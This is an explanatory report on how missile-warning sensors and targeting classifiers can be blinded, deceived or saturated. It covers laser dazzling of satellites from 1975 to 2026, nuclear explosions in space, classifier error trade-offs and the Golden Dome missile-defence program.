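# Blinding, deceiving and saturating missile-warning sensors and AI targeting systems

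## How missiles are detected and identified, and how that can be attacked

A missile defense tries to destroy a missile, or the warhead it carries, before it reaches its target. It needs sensors to detect the missile, mainly infrared telescopes on satellites and large radars on the ground and at sea, and software to work out what each object is and where it is going. Targeting systems, which pick out vehicles, launchers or buildings to attack, also rely on sensors and software. An adversary can therefore attack these instead of the weapons. *Blinding* uses light, radiation or physical attack to stop a sensor from seeing, temporarily or permanently. *Deception* makes a sensor, software or a person mistake one thing for another. *Saturation* presents more objects than a defense can track, sort or engage in the time it has.

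The intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers, is the hardest missile to defend against. "Ballistic" means that its engines burn for only the first few minutes, after which it coasts like a thrown ball. In the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a panel of physicists assessed whether the United States could stop a single ICBM from North Korea, or ten fired in quick succession. The panel concluded that US capabilities are low and will probably stay low for 15 years.

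### One missile, from launch to impact

A missile fired from North Korea at Boston covers about 11,000 kilometers in about 40 minutes.

A missile's engines burn during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes for most current ICBMs. The panel puts it at only about 170 seconds for North Korea's newer solid-fuel Hwasong-18, compared with 289 seconds for the older liquid-fuel Hwasong-15. Infrared satellites detect the hot, bright exhaust within about a minute of launch. The main American ones belong to the Space Based Infrared System. According to Lockheed Martin's *Space-Based Missile Warning, Tracking & Defense*, they use scanning sensors, which sweep back and forth over a wide area, and staring sensors, which watch one area continuously. Radars near the launch site add the missile's position and speed. Two of these radars are in Japan, and any US Navy ships in the area with the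 Aegis radar and missile system can help.

When the engines stop, the hot exhaust that satellites see best disappears. The midcourse phase that follows lasts 20 to 30 minutes. The missile releases its warhead, which is about a meter long, along with the spent final stage, scraps of insulation and perhaps decoys, which are objects meant to pass for the warhead. With no air to slow the lighter pieces, everything follows the same path. Engineers call this group of objects the threat cloud. The objects are near room temperature, so they glow faintly, mostly in long-wave infrared, and a sensor looking down at the warm Earth has trouble picking them out.

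Radar is the main sensor here. Big tracking radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland follow the cloud. Two others are used to try to tell warheads from decoys and debris, a task called discrimination. The floating Sea-Based X-band Radar uses a wavelength of about three centimeters, which gives fine detail, but it has what the panel calls a "soda straw" field of view and cannot track several missiles at once. It is also useful only if it is already in the right part of the ocean. The Long-Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska can track several missiles for a long time, but its longer wavelength gives less detail.

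The last sensor is on the interceptor. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which the panel describes as the only system in place to protect the continental United States from ICBMs, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a 1.4-meter-long kill vehicle that homes in on its target by infrared and destroys it by collision. The cloud comes into the kill vehicle's view about one minute before impact. At first it appears as a set of points, and shapes become visible only in the last few seconds. For most of that minute, the onboard computer can use little more than each point's brightness, how that brightness changes, and any data received from the ground.

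The terminal phase begins when the objects re-enter the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and it lasts less than a minute. Drag slows light objects much more than heavy ones, so radars can now distinguish lightweight decoys from the warhead. This is the most reliable method of discrimination, but the atmosphere separates out the lightweight decoys only in the final ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. Only very fast interceptors based close to the target could use the information.

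### From detection to confirmation

The defense uses these sensors to carry out five tasks in sequence. It must *detect* a launch, *track* what was launched by joining separate sightings into one path, *classify* each object, *assign* a weapon to the objects that matter, and *confirm* the result. Each task uses the output of the one before it, so an early error affects all the later tasks.

Time is short throughout, and shortest for weapons meant to hit a missile during boost. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, interviewed in Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, points out that defenders have a few minutes to notice the launch, recognize it as a threat and decide to fire, after which the interceptor still has to reach the missile.

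If a defense could check the result of each shot, it could fire once, look, and fire again only when necessary, which would save many interceptors. The United States has put an experimental system for this on commercial satellites. It consists of 22 small payloads, each with three single-pixel light detectors to pick up the flash of a collision. The physicists' panel thinks the system might distinguish a destroyed warhead from a burst balloon, but doubts that it could distinguish a warhead from a piece of the booster. The United States has never tested this way of shooting with its Ground-based Midcourse Defense, whose operators would instead fire four or five interceptors at every object they could not rule out as a warhead.

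Defenses often fail for reasons other than detection. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) gives three recent examples from drone defense. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Staff at the base saw them but could not establish their intent, and nobody there had the authority to act. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. No one fired at the attack drone, and it killed three soldiers. In the Red Sea, US warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as their targets. These drones were much slower and simpler threats than an ICBM, which makes the failures more worrying.

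### Where each attack takes effect

Blinding stops sensors from supplying data at the start of the chain. Methods include pointing a laser at a satellite, setting off a nuclear explosion in space, and firing an ordinary missile at a radar. Even partial blinding can be useful because long-range interception depends on a series of sensors tracking the cloud of objects in turn. When one sensor drops out, the tracking error grows until another picks the objects up. Radars close to the adversary are the most valuable for early tracking and also the easiest to reach with short-range missiles.

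Deception lets the defense keep receiving data but leads it to draw the wrong conclusions. The adversary can make decoys that look like the warhead or disguise the warhead as a decoy, a technique called anti-simulation.

Saturation uses up the defender's time or interceptors. The American system has 44 interceptors, so if it fires four or five at each object, it can engage eight to eleven objects, whether they are warheads or balloons.

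That last clause is why the attacks work so well together. A decoy that fools the classifier also uses up interceptors, and a crude decoy is good enough when the discrimination radar is blinded. Remedies tend to address one attack at a time. For example, the planned Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles instead of one, so each launch can engage more objects, which helps against saturation but doesn't help identify the warhead.

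### What a classifier does, and its two errors

A classifier is software that assigns an object to a category. Engineers may write its rules by hand, or a machine-learning program may derive them from thousands of labeled examples. Either way, the software usually turns measurements (brightness, temperature, radar echo, motion) into a score, and anything that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a threat.

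The classifier can miss a real warhead (a missed threat) or flag a harmless object (a false alarm). In practice, some debris scores higher than some warheads, so no threshold avoids both errors, and raising it to reduce false alarms means missing more warheads.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one missile releases a warhead and 20 harmless objects, and the defense fires four interceptors at each object it flags. The scores for warheads and harmless objects form bell curves of the same width, with averages two standard deviations apart.

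| Threshold | Chance of missing the warhead | Chance of flagging each harmless object | Objects flagged, on average | Interceptors used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (at the warheads' average) | 50% | 2% | 1 | 4 |
| Midway | 16% | 16% | 4 | 16 |
| Lenient (at the harmless objects' average) | 2% | 50% | 11 | 44 |

With the lenient setting, the defense almost never overlooks the warhead, but it uses the entire American stock of interceptors on one missile. The strict setting uses few interceptors, but the defense loses a city half the time, even if every interceptor hits its target. Engineering alone can't determine the right setting, because the choice depends on how bad each error would be. The balance is different in early warning, where a false alarm could persuade a government that it is under nuclear attack.

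A defense can both miss fewer warheads and engage fewer decoys only if the score curves for warheads and decoys overlap less, which requires better sensors or better information about the objects. The adversary tries to make the curves overlap more. If decoys and warheads score exactly alike, a defense that wants to engage 98% of the warheads must also engage 98% of the decoys.

### Why an adversary is not like noise

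Engineers usually report a classifier's quality as its average accuracy over a set of test cases. That is a sensible measure when errors come from cloud, sensor faults or stray reflections, but less so when an adversary deliberately chooses inputs that cause errors.

A classifier that is right in 99 of 100 tests will miss about one object in 100 when the objects vary at random. But if its errors have something in common, such as a particular coating or way of tumbling, an adversary who discovers this can build every object that way. Accuracy on the objects that actually arrive may then fall close to zero while the test result stays at 99%. The defender therefore needs to know the classifier's accuracy in the worst case an opponent could build, which is much harder to measure than its average accuracy on a test set. In machine learning, an input deliberately altered to cause an error is called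 an adversarial example, and it can be physical, such as a printed pattern on a vehicle.

For the same reason, firing several interceptors at one target may not overcome a good decoy. If the first kill vehicle steers toward the wrong object, the others are likely to do so too, and the American Physical Society panel warns that extra interceptors do not help in that situation. A common argument for firing several assumes instead that failures are independent. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense has destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. If each interceptor had a 55% chance and failures were independent, at least one of four would succeed about 96% of the time (one minus 0.45 to the fourth power). The 55% is also a poor guide to performance against hostile decoys, because where those tests included decoys, the testers had made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and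 had programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference.

The adversary cannot inspect the classifier or rehearse against the real sensors, and lookalike decoys might need flight tests, which other countries can watch. These limits give the defender some protection, but probably less than they seem to. The panel notes that balloons that enclose a warhead might need only ground tests, which can be done indoors and out of sight. A 2010 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, recommended that outside laboratories play the adversary by sending "Red Team" challenges against the missile-defense system.

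### Golden Dome

The United States now wants a defense against far more than a few North Korean missiles. On January 27, 2025 President Trump signed an order, published as the Federal Register's *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), for a shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any country, including Russia and China. The shield is to include tracking satellites, orbiting interceptors that hit missiles during boost, other interceptors that hit them near the end of their flight, means of destroying missiles before launch, and "non-kinetic" weapons, which work without a collision. General Michael Guetlein, director of the program, which was soon renamed Golden Dome, gave its first public details in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the Pentagon would link mostly existing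 systems to defend against a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation", and by 2035 it would add newer technologies. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The first large tests of the whole system focused on command-and-control software, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The Pentagon has not published the design. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which the Pentagon has refused to brief, estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out the order in full. The Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion for fiscal 2027, but Senate appropriators proposed about $9.8 billion, as DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported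 in November.

### Where machine learning is in use

The clearest public evidence of machine learning in missile defense is for supporting work, such as evaluating sensor designs and testing software. The Space Force's Space Systems Command lists machine learning among its tools for judging whether a proposed sensor design could track missiles well enough. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes language models that help engineers check the Next Generation Interceptor's flight software and write test cases for it. It presents an interceptor that improves its own guidance from flight data only as a goal.

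Public records show research into machine learning for discrimination. A Missile Defense Agency budget document lists an extra $2.6 million in fiscal 2018 for computing to develop and test machine learning, and plans for the following year included deep-learning algorithms to discriminate missiles. It is not publicly known whether any of this work has reached a working radar or kill vehicle. The current kill vehicle compares its sensor readings with data that engineers loaded beforehand about the warhead's expected appearance.

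*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a September solicitation from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The office wants AI that merges radar, satellite, video and intelligence data and issues alerts with a confidence score within five seconds, preferably two. It says existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", which is essentially the threat-cloud problem. The Pentagon seems not to have a tool that meets these requirements, though classified programs may be further along.

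Command and control is at a similar stage. Guetlein has said that Golden Dome can run "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift toward automation as a threat speeds up. Defense One (2025) reported an industry proposal in which software would recommend intercepts while people supervise, cutting a fire-control crew from a dozen to two. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, searched its contract awards and found neither the rule that connects sensor to shooter nor a test that would prove it.

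Ground targeting is much further along. Armed forces openly use detectors, software that finds and labels objects in images, to pick out vehicles and launchers in drone and satellite pictures. Many such detectors are freely available, so an opponent can practice fooling them.

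## Lasers aimed at satellites, from 1975 to 2026

The first sensor to detect a missile launch is usually a telescope on a satellite, and a laser on the ground can shine into it. Officials and journalists have reported or suspected such attacks since 1975. The people who fired the laser announced the act and named the satellite in only one case, an American test in 1997. In the others, officials disagree about what happened, or the main source is the government that owns the laser.

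### How light disables a sensor

A satellite's telescope uses a wide mirror to focus light on a detector made up of many small light-sensitive elements called pixels. Each pixel measures the light from one patch of ground. A laser shining into the telescope can give some pixels far more light than the ground does, hiding that part of the picture in glare. This effect, called dazzling, does not harm the detector and ends when the laser stops. A much stronger beam causes lasting damage, either to the pixels or to the thin color filter in front of them.

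A satellite's imaging sensor is the part most vulnerable to a laser because the telescope concentrates the beam on it. In *Effects of Chinese Laser Ranging on Imaging Satellites*, Butt (2009) used the example of a mirror one meter across and a pixel a hundredth of a millimeter wide. With those dimensions, light is roughly ten billion times as concentrated on the pixel as on the mirror. The rest of the satellite receives only the unfocused beam. Butt found that the lasers scientists use to measure orbits are too weak to harm any part of a satellite except its imaging sensor.

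Diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes the mirror's edge, puts about 16% of the laser light the telescope collects into rings around the laser's image, and flaws in the optics scatter a little more. A laser can therefore hide a small area of ground around it as well as the spot where it stands, but never anything beyond the telescope's field of view. To hide something by dazzling, an army has to put the laser close to it, and the bright patch in the picture then shows analysts where to look again.

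A laser's effect on a satellite depends first on where the satellite's telescope is pointing. If the laser is outside the field of view, stray light may slightly raise the detector's background level, which operators could notice in routine checks. If the laser is inside the field of view but its image falls beside the detector, scattered light can still dazzle the detector. The effect is worst when the image falls directly on the detector. Wavelength also matters because most imaging detectors sit behind filters that let through one band of color. A laser outside that band cannot dazzle them, though a strong enough one can burn the filter.

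The attacker also has little time. A high-resolution imaging satellite orbits at 1,000 kilometers or less and moves at about seven kilometers per second. It is visible from a ground station for about 15 minutes, but its telescope covers only about ten kilometers of ground at once, so the station is in the telescope's field of view for about 1.5 seconds. Many of these satellites use a single row of pixels to build up the picture line by line, like a desktop scanner, and that row images the laser's location for about a ten-thousandth of a second.

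### Why warning satellites are different

The main American warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays above the same point on the equator.

| | Imaging satellite in low orbit | Warning satellite in geostationary orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laser | Typically several hundred kilometers | About 36,000 kilometers |
| Time above the laser's horizon | About 15 minutes per pass | Permanent |
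| Ground in view | About 10 kilometers across | Much of a hemisphere |
| Time the laser stays in view | About 1.5 seconds | As long as the sensor covers that region |
| Strength of the same beam on arrival | 1 (at 800 kilometers) | About 1/2,000 |

The warning satellite is exposed for much longer, but to a much weaker beam. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so at 45 times the distance it covers an area about 2,000 times as large.

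Weather also favors the warning satellite. Thick cloud blocks a ground laser. This doesn't matter to someone hiding from an imaging satellite, because the cloud blocks the satellite's view too. But a missile climbs out of the cloud within about a minute, and the warning satellite can then see it while the cloud still blocks the laser. The air gives some protection too, because it strongly absorbs certain infrared wavelengths. A sensor that works at those wavelengths receives little light from the ground, including laser light, but can still detect a missile's exhaust once the missile is above most of the atmosphere. Such a sensor detects launches later, because seeing one in its first seconds requires wavelengths that the air lets through.

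Infrared sensors are probably easier to damage than the silicon detectors that Butt's estimates assume. Silicon detectors tolerate at least ten times as much laser light as other common types, but ordinary silicon does not respond to the infrared wavelengths at which missile exhaust is brightest. Butt's figures are for imaging satellites in low orbit, and it would be a mistake to apply them to warning satellites.

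Blinding a warning satellite also has much worse consequences than blinding an imaging satellite. An analyst who loses part of a photograph can wait for the next satellite, but a warning satellite that is blind during a missile's short boost phase misses the launch. A government whose warning satellites suddenly went blind might also conclude that a nuclear attack was about to start, which gives an adversary a strong reason not to blind them unless it is planning such an attack.

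### The gas fires of 1975 and the test of 1997

In October and November 1975, intense infrared light from the Soviet Union reached American warning satellites several times, on one occasion reportedly for more than four hours. The trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported in December that the cause might be a laser. Donald Rumsfeld, the new Secretary of Defense, soon attributed the light to fires along broken natural-gas pipelines.

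That explanation is plausible, because engineers had designed the satellites to detect burning fuel, and a ruptured gas pipeline can burn for hours. But Rumsfeld also had a diplomatic reason to prefer it. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two countries had promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check the other's compliance. Accusing Moscow of a laser attack would have come close to accusing it of breaking the treaty, in the middle of talks on further arms limits. The Pentagon did not publish the sensor data that might have settled the matter. It accepted that bright light had reached the satellites, so that claim is well supported, but the evidence that anyone aimed the light is weak.

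The best-documented case is from October 17, 1997, when the US Army fired the Mid-Infrared Advanced Chemical Laser (MIRACL) from White Sands, New Mexico, at MSTI-3, an Air Force satellite near the end of its working life. MSTI-3 carried infrared sensors for studying how the Earth looks to a satellite searching for missiles, so this is the closest publicly known test to an attack on a missile-tracking sensor. The Pentagon said it wanted to learn how vulnerable American satellites were. Critics saw it as an anti-satellite weapon test, and Congress had blocked such tests with MIRACL in the early 1990s.

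MIRACL malfunctioned, but the more worrying result was that a far weaker laser, which the team had for alignment and tracking, temporarily swamped the satellite's sensor on its own. A laser much weaker than MIRACL can evidently dazzle an infrared sensor in low orbit, at least under favorable conditions. Conditions in this test were very favorable because the Americans knew the satellite's orbit and sensors exactly and controlled where it pointed, and nobody attacking a foreign satellite would have all these advantages.

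### The reports of 2006 and Butt's alternative explanation

In September 2006 the newspaper *Defense News* reported that China had fired high-power lasers at American spy satellites over its territory. The story relied on unnamed officials. According to *Chinese Laser vs. U.S. Sats* (2006), an account from the same month, they spoke of "several tests over the past several years" and could not say when the first took place. The Nautilus Institute's *Assessing China's ASAT Program* dates the illuminations to August and September 2006. (ASAT is short for "anti-satellite".)

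Officials who spoke on the record disagreed. Command Sergeant Major David Lady, of the US military's missile-defense command, said operators had wondered about a "sudden decline in effectiveness" as satellites passed over China, and that sensors on Kwajalein atoll in the Pacific had detected the beams. Donald Kerr, then director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, confirmed that something had happened but said it had not materially damaged a satellite's ability to collect information. General James Cartwright, then in charge of US military operations in space, said there was no clear indication that China had disrupted American satellites on purpose.

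Butt suggested that the Chinese might have been measuring the satellites' orbits. In satellite laser ranging, a station fires very short pulses of light at a satellite and times their return, and several stations together can fix an orbit to within a centimeter. The international ranging network had forty stations in 23 countries, including seven in China. They mainly target satellites that carry special mirrors to send the light back. Spy satellites don't carry these mirrors, so ranging to them takes a stronger laser. A station in Shanghai was already experimenting with one on space debris. An army could use the orbit measurements to predict exactly when a spy satellite will pass overhead and hide things before it arrives.

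Butt then calculated what ranging would do to an imaging satellite passing over the station. A ranging laser is off almost all the time. At ten pulses a second, about 15 pulses arrive during the 1.5 seconds in which the telescope has the station in view. The detector records about 15,000 lines of the picture in that time, so even if every pulse dazzles it, only one line in a thousand is affected. A pulse could do lasting damage only if it arrived during the ten-thousandth of a second in which the detector is imaging the station itself. Since the pulses are a tenth of a second apart, the chance of this is 0.0001 divided by 0.1, or one in a thousand per pass. For Shanghai's stronger debris laser, it is about two in a thousand. As Butt concluded, this makes ranging an ineffective weapon.

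Analysts could also use these figures to tell an attack from a measurement. Ranging would leave a few bright, evenly spaced lines in an otherwise normal picture, while a laser meant to hide the ground would have to shine almost continuously and would blot out an unbroken patch. The satellite's position when the laser fires is another clue. A careful ranging station avoids firing when the satellite is high overhead, because the satellite's telescope may be looking straight down at the laser, and measures the orbit while the satellite is lower in the sky. Butt proposed making this an international rule, with no unauthorized ranging within 30 degrees of the vertical. If countries adopted it, a laser that fired at a satellite directly overhead would be much harder to explain as a scientific instrument.

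The ranging theory fits what Kerr and Cartwright said. It fits Lady's account less well, because losing one line in a thousand would hardly be a "sudden decline in effectiveness". At a 2009 briefing covered by Space Daily, Butt and the space analyst Brian Weeden thought a hostile weapons test unlikely, but allowed that China might have been testing whether the United States could detect a laser hitting its satellites. The images that would settle the question are secret. Chinese lasers very probably illuminated American satellites in 2006, but the public evidence does not show why.

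### Peresvet and China's laser sites

President Putin unveiled Peresvet, a Russian truck-mounted laser, in March 2018. In December 2019 Russia's military leaders said that it was on duty with five divisions of mobile missiles, to conceal their movements. That role makes technical sense because mobile missiles survive by being hard to find. Dazzling hides only the ground near the laser, so the laser has to travel with the missiles.

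In 2022 Yuri Borisov, then a Russian deputy prime minister, claimed that Peresvet could blind reconnaissance satellites at altitudes of up to 1,500 kilometers. Russia has released video of the vehicles but does not seem to have published any evidence of their effect on a satellite. *DIA's Challenges to Security in Space 2026* (Karabashian, 2026) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency lists Peresvet and a second Russian laser, Kalina, as systems for dazzling imaging satellites. The agreement between two rival governments is fairly good evidence of Peresvet's purpose, but only Russia has vouched for its performance.

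China has disclosed much less, and most of the public evidence comes from satellite photographs of buildings. An analysis in SpaceNews counts five Chinese laser bases. One, in Xinjiang in the far west, has four main buildings. One building is probably for tracking satellites, and the other three may contain lasers that could dazzle or disable satellite sensors. The description matches a complex in Bohu county whose buildings have sliding roofs. The photographs are weaker evidence of the site's purpose than of its location, because observatories and ranging stations also have such roofs.

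A fixed site is also less useful than a mobile laser for hiding things, because it can conceal only its own surroundings unless it permanently damages a sensor. An enemy can find it, too. According to the SpaceNews analysis, all five bases are vulnerable to attack from the air if the other four resemble the one in Xinjiang.

### What the agencies and analysts reported in 2026

American officials have warned about Chinese lasers since at least 1998, when the Pentagon told Congress that China might already be able to damage particularly vulnerable satellite sensors "under specific conditions". In January 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to field a laser against sensors in low orbit by 2020. It thought that stronger lasers, able to damage the structure of satellites that have no optical sensors, might follow by the mid-to-late 2020s. The agency's 2022 report still described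 China's capability against satellite sensors as "limited", as DefenseScoop noted. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* repeats the mid-to-late 2020s as the possible date for the stronger lasers.

The agency's latest report, published on October 26, 2026, says China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt, degrade or damage satellites in low orbit. It adds a warning that China could have directed-energy weapons in orbit by the late 2020s. Such weapons include high-power microwaves as well as lasers. The report also stresses that blinding imagery satellites would deny an opponent "the ability to monitor, track, and target forces".

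A weapon in orbit would avoid some of the limits on ground lasers, because it would have no cloud or air in the way and could get much closer to its target. In principle, getting closer would remove much of the protection that a warning satellite gets from being 36,000 kilometers away. But the agency is forecasting what China could do, and there is no public evidence that China has tested such a weapon in orbit.

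The people who publicize these warnings often have an interest in them. Karabashian wrote for DeepSat, a company that is developing satellites for very low orbits and argues that the report shows a need for them. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted the military commentator Song Zhongping, who accused Washington of exaggerating the threat to justify its own weapons. Song could point to Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, who had acknowledged on September 14 that the United States already has weapons in orbit, without describing them.

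Kulacki (2009), in *Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Technology in Chinese Open-Source Publications*, argued that the American assessments relied on a small set of poorly evaluated Chinese sources and that some of their claims were demonstrably wrong. Kulacki, like Butt, worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes weapons in space. The criticism is also 17 years old, and the agencies have presumably gathered more evidence since. But their public reports include little of the evidence behind their conclusions, so outsiders still cannot check them.

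Independent analysts, who rely on public information, report that many countries are interested in lasers but none has openly used one in war. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries up to the end of February. It concludes that current conflicts involve only non-destructive attacks on space systems, and lists France and Germany among the countries interested in lasers for such attacks. Most of the attacks analysts can document are jamming and hacking. In *The Counterspace Surge*, Samson and Brett (2026) count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the war between Russia and Ukraine from February 2022 to March 2025. A year earlier, a report by the think tank CSIS (reprinted by The Republic of Agora, 2025) found no public sign that any country had tested or used a laser dazzler since CSIS's previous annual assessment.

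No one has publicly shown that a laser has blinded a missile-warning satellite in wartime, or that a hostile laser has permanently damaged any satellite. Secrecy may partly explain this, because a government that admits its satellite was blinded tells the attacker that the method works. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for commercial imaging satellites, which have photographed Russian forces constantly since 2022 and whose owners sell the pictures to many customers. If Russia's Peresvet laser had regularly dazzled these satellites, someone would probably have noticed and said so.

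### Defenses and their costs

The simplest defense is a filter that blocks the laser's wavelength, but it also blocks useful light at that wavelength and doesn't stop lasers at other wavelengths. A filter that passes a narrower band of light keeps out more lasers but dims the whole image. The hardest laser to filter out is one in the band the sensor needs.

A shutter can save the detector from lasting damage, but the satellite sees nothing while it is closed, so an attacker who wants only a few seconds of cover still succeeds. The shutter must also close in time, and in Butt's example the laser's image is on the detector for only a ten-thousandth of a second. Closing the shutter is usually worthwhile for an imaging satellite, which loses a small piece of one picture, but a warning satellite could miss the launch it was there to detect. Neither filters nor shutters adequately protect a satellite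 from a nuclear explosion in space, whose radiation can also damage the electronics.

The defender can also look from several angles. A satellite that can tilt its telescope may be able to photograph a site from the side, when the laser's operators do not expect it, though the picture is less sharp because the site is farther away and there is more air in between. Two satellites that watch from different directions at the same moment force the attacker to track and dazzle both, which probably takes a second laser. The defender has to pay for the second satellite, and large constellations extend the same idea at a much higher price. Radar satellites can also take images, and visible and infrared light does not dazzle them, but the Defense Intelligence Agency reports that China has jammers for use against them.

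Laser-warning sensors record the direction, wavelength and timing of incoming laser light. They add weight, use power and do not protect a satellite on their own, but they can trigger a shutter and help operators distinguish a laser from a faulty component or a gas fire. A government that wanted to publicly accuse another country would have to decide how much of this data to release, because it would also reveal what the government's satellites can detect.

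## Nuclear explosions in space and Russia's reported satellite weapon

A nuclear explosion in space can disable many satellites and interfere with radars on the ground, whereas a laser can blind only a satellite it is pointed at. Most of the evidence about these effects comes from a few tests between 1958 and 1962. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so nobody has measured the effects on modern equipment.

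### Starfish Prime

On July 9, 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometers above the Pacific, near Johnston Island. The warhead was roughly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, the sky glowed and the explosion's electromagnetic pulse put out a few hundred streetlights.

The effect on satellites took longer to appear. At least six failed or lost power over the following months, and a common estimate is that the explosion disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. The US Navy's Transit 4B and a research satellite called TRAAC stopped transmitting within about five weeks. Telstar 1, the first satellite to relay live television across the Atlantic, was launched the day after the explosion. It failed in November, recovered briefly in January and stopped for good in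 February 1963. Soviet nuclear tests in space that autumn had added to the radiation, so Starfish Prime was probably not the only cause.

The damage came in two stages. Space has no air to turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into a fireball and blast wave, so most of that energy leaves immediately as X-rays. This prompt radiation can burn out electronics, but it weakens with the square of the distance and cannot pass through the Earth. If satellites were spread evenly at an altitude of 550 kilometers, an explosion at 400 kilometers would have a direct line of sight to about one in eight of them, and only the nearer ones would be likely to fail immediately.

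Trapped electrons did most of the damage in 1962. Radioactive debris from a bomb gives off fast electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field traps many of them. They spiral back and forth between the northern and southern hemispheres and drift around the planet, forming a belt within hours. A satellite that crosses the belt absorbs radiation on every orbit. The electrons gradually ruin its electronics and degrade its solar cells, which cuts its power. Telstar encountered about 100 times as much radiation as its designers had expected. At that rate, a satellite built to withstand ten years of natural radiation would receive its ten-year dose in about five weeks. Some of the Starfish electrons were still in orbit five years later.

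The main American missile-warning satellites are much less exposed to an explosion in low orbit. They orbit at about 36,000 kilometers, where the X-rays would be more than a thousand times weaker than they would be 1,000 kilometers from the explosion, and most of the trapped electrons would stay far below them. The newer American tracking satellites orbit much lower, so they do not have this protection.

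### How an explosion hides missiles from radar

A nuclear explosion in space could make a defense lose track of a missile even if every satellite survived. The explosion strips electrons from the thin air at high altitude, and the resulting ionized gas absorbs and bends radar signals. In the American Physical Society panel's example, a one-megaton explosion at 400 kilometers would create an ionized region more than 400 kilometers across. Within 15 minutes, the region would extend from below 300 kilometers to nearly 1,000 kilometers in altitude. Radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it.

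The radar wave loses energy by shaking free electrons, which collide with other particles and turn that energy into heat. At a higher frequency, the wave's electric field reverses direction sooner, so the electrons pick up less speed between reversals. Doubling the frequency halves their speed and cuts the energy they take from the wave to a quarter. Attenuation, the weakening of the signal, therefore falls with the square of the frequency.

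The difference is large because absorption compounds, as it does through layers of tinted glass. A cloud is in effect 46 times thinner for a radar at 3 gigahertz than for an early-warning radar at 0.44 gigahertz. The table shows a hypothetical cloud through which only one part in 100,000 of the early-warning radar's signal survives the trip out and back.

| Type of radar | Frequency | Effective thickness of the cloud | Signal that survives |
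|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning (UHF band) | 0.44 GHz | 1 | 0.001% |
| Long-Range Discrimination Radar (S-band) | About 3 GHz | 1/46 | 78% |
| Sea-Based X-band Radar | About 10 GHz | 1/517 | 98% |

The cloud also bends the radar signal. Because it is denser in some places than in others, it bends the signal by varying amounts, and the radar places the target in the wrong direction. In 1963 Pentagon researchers measured this effect in ionized regions much smaller and 10 to 100 times less dense than those a nuclear explosion would create. UHF radars still misplaced their targets by an average of four kilometers. The strength of the echo, which indicates how large an object appears to the radar, varied by a factor of 10,000. The panel concludes that the early-warning radars the American system uses for tracking could not follow objects in or behind a cloud from a real explosion.

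The panel thinks S-band and X-band radars might still track the objects for part of their flight. But an echo that keeps changing in strength would make it much harder to tell a warhead from a decoy. The rest of the system would also help these radars less. The Sea-Based X-band Radar has a very narrow field of view, so it relies on other sensors to locate the objects first, and an early-warning radar that is off by four kilometers does this poorly.

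The explosion also affects infrared sensors, including those on kill vehicles. The air and debris it heats glow much more brightly than a warhead, over a similarly large area. The glow is patchy and changing, so software can't subtract it from the image as it could a uniform glow, and a faint point of light is easily lost in it. The panel says kill vehicles might be unable to detect warheads against such a background, but adds that researchers have studied this effect less than radar blackout.

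An attacker could do all this with a warhead on an ordinary missile, without a satellite weapon. The panel points out that an incoming warhead could go off as an interceptor approached or struck it. An attacker with several missiles could then lose the first and still benefit, because the later ones would fly behind the cloud. The panel thinks North Korea could set off nuclear explosions in space, and that these could defeat any current or planned midcourse defense. The one-megaton example may overstate what North Korea could do now, since most estimates of its largest test, in 2017, are a quarter of a megaton or less. But the 1963 measurements suggest that even a much weaker cloud would cause serious tracking errors.

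### The weapon that US officials describe

In February 2024 the White House confirmed reports that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites, according to a July 2024 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. *US intelligence points to advances in Russia's nuclear capabilities*, by Barnes, Demirjian and colleagues, reported that the US administration had briefed Congress and European allies. President Putin replied that Russia opposed putting nuclear weapons in space. But in April 2024 Russia vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on such weapons in space.

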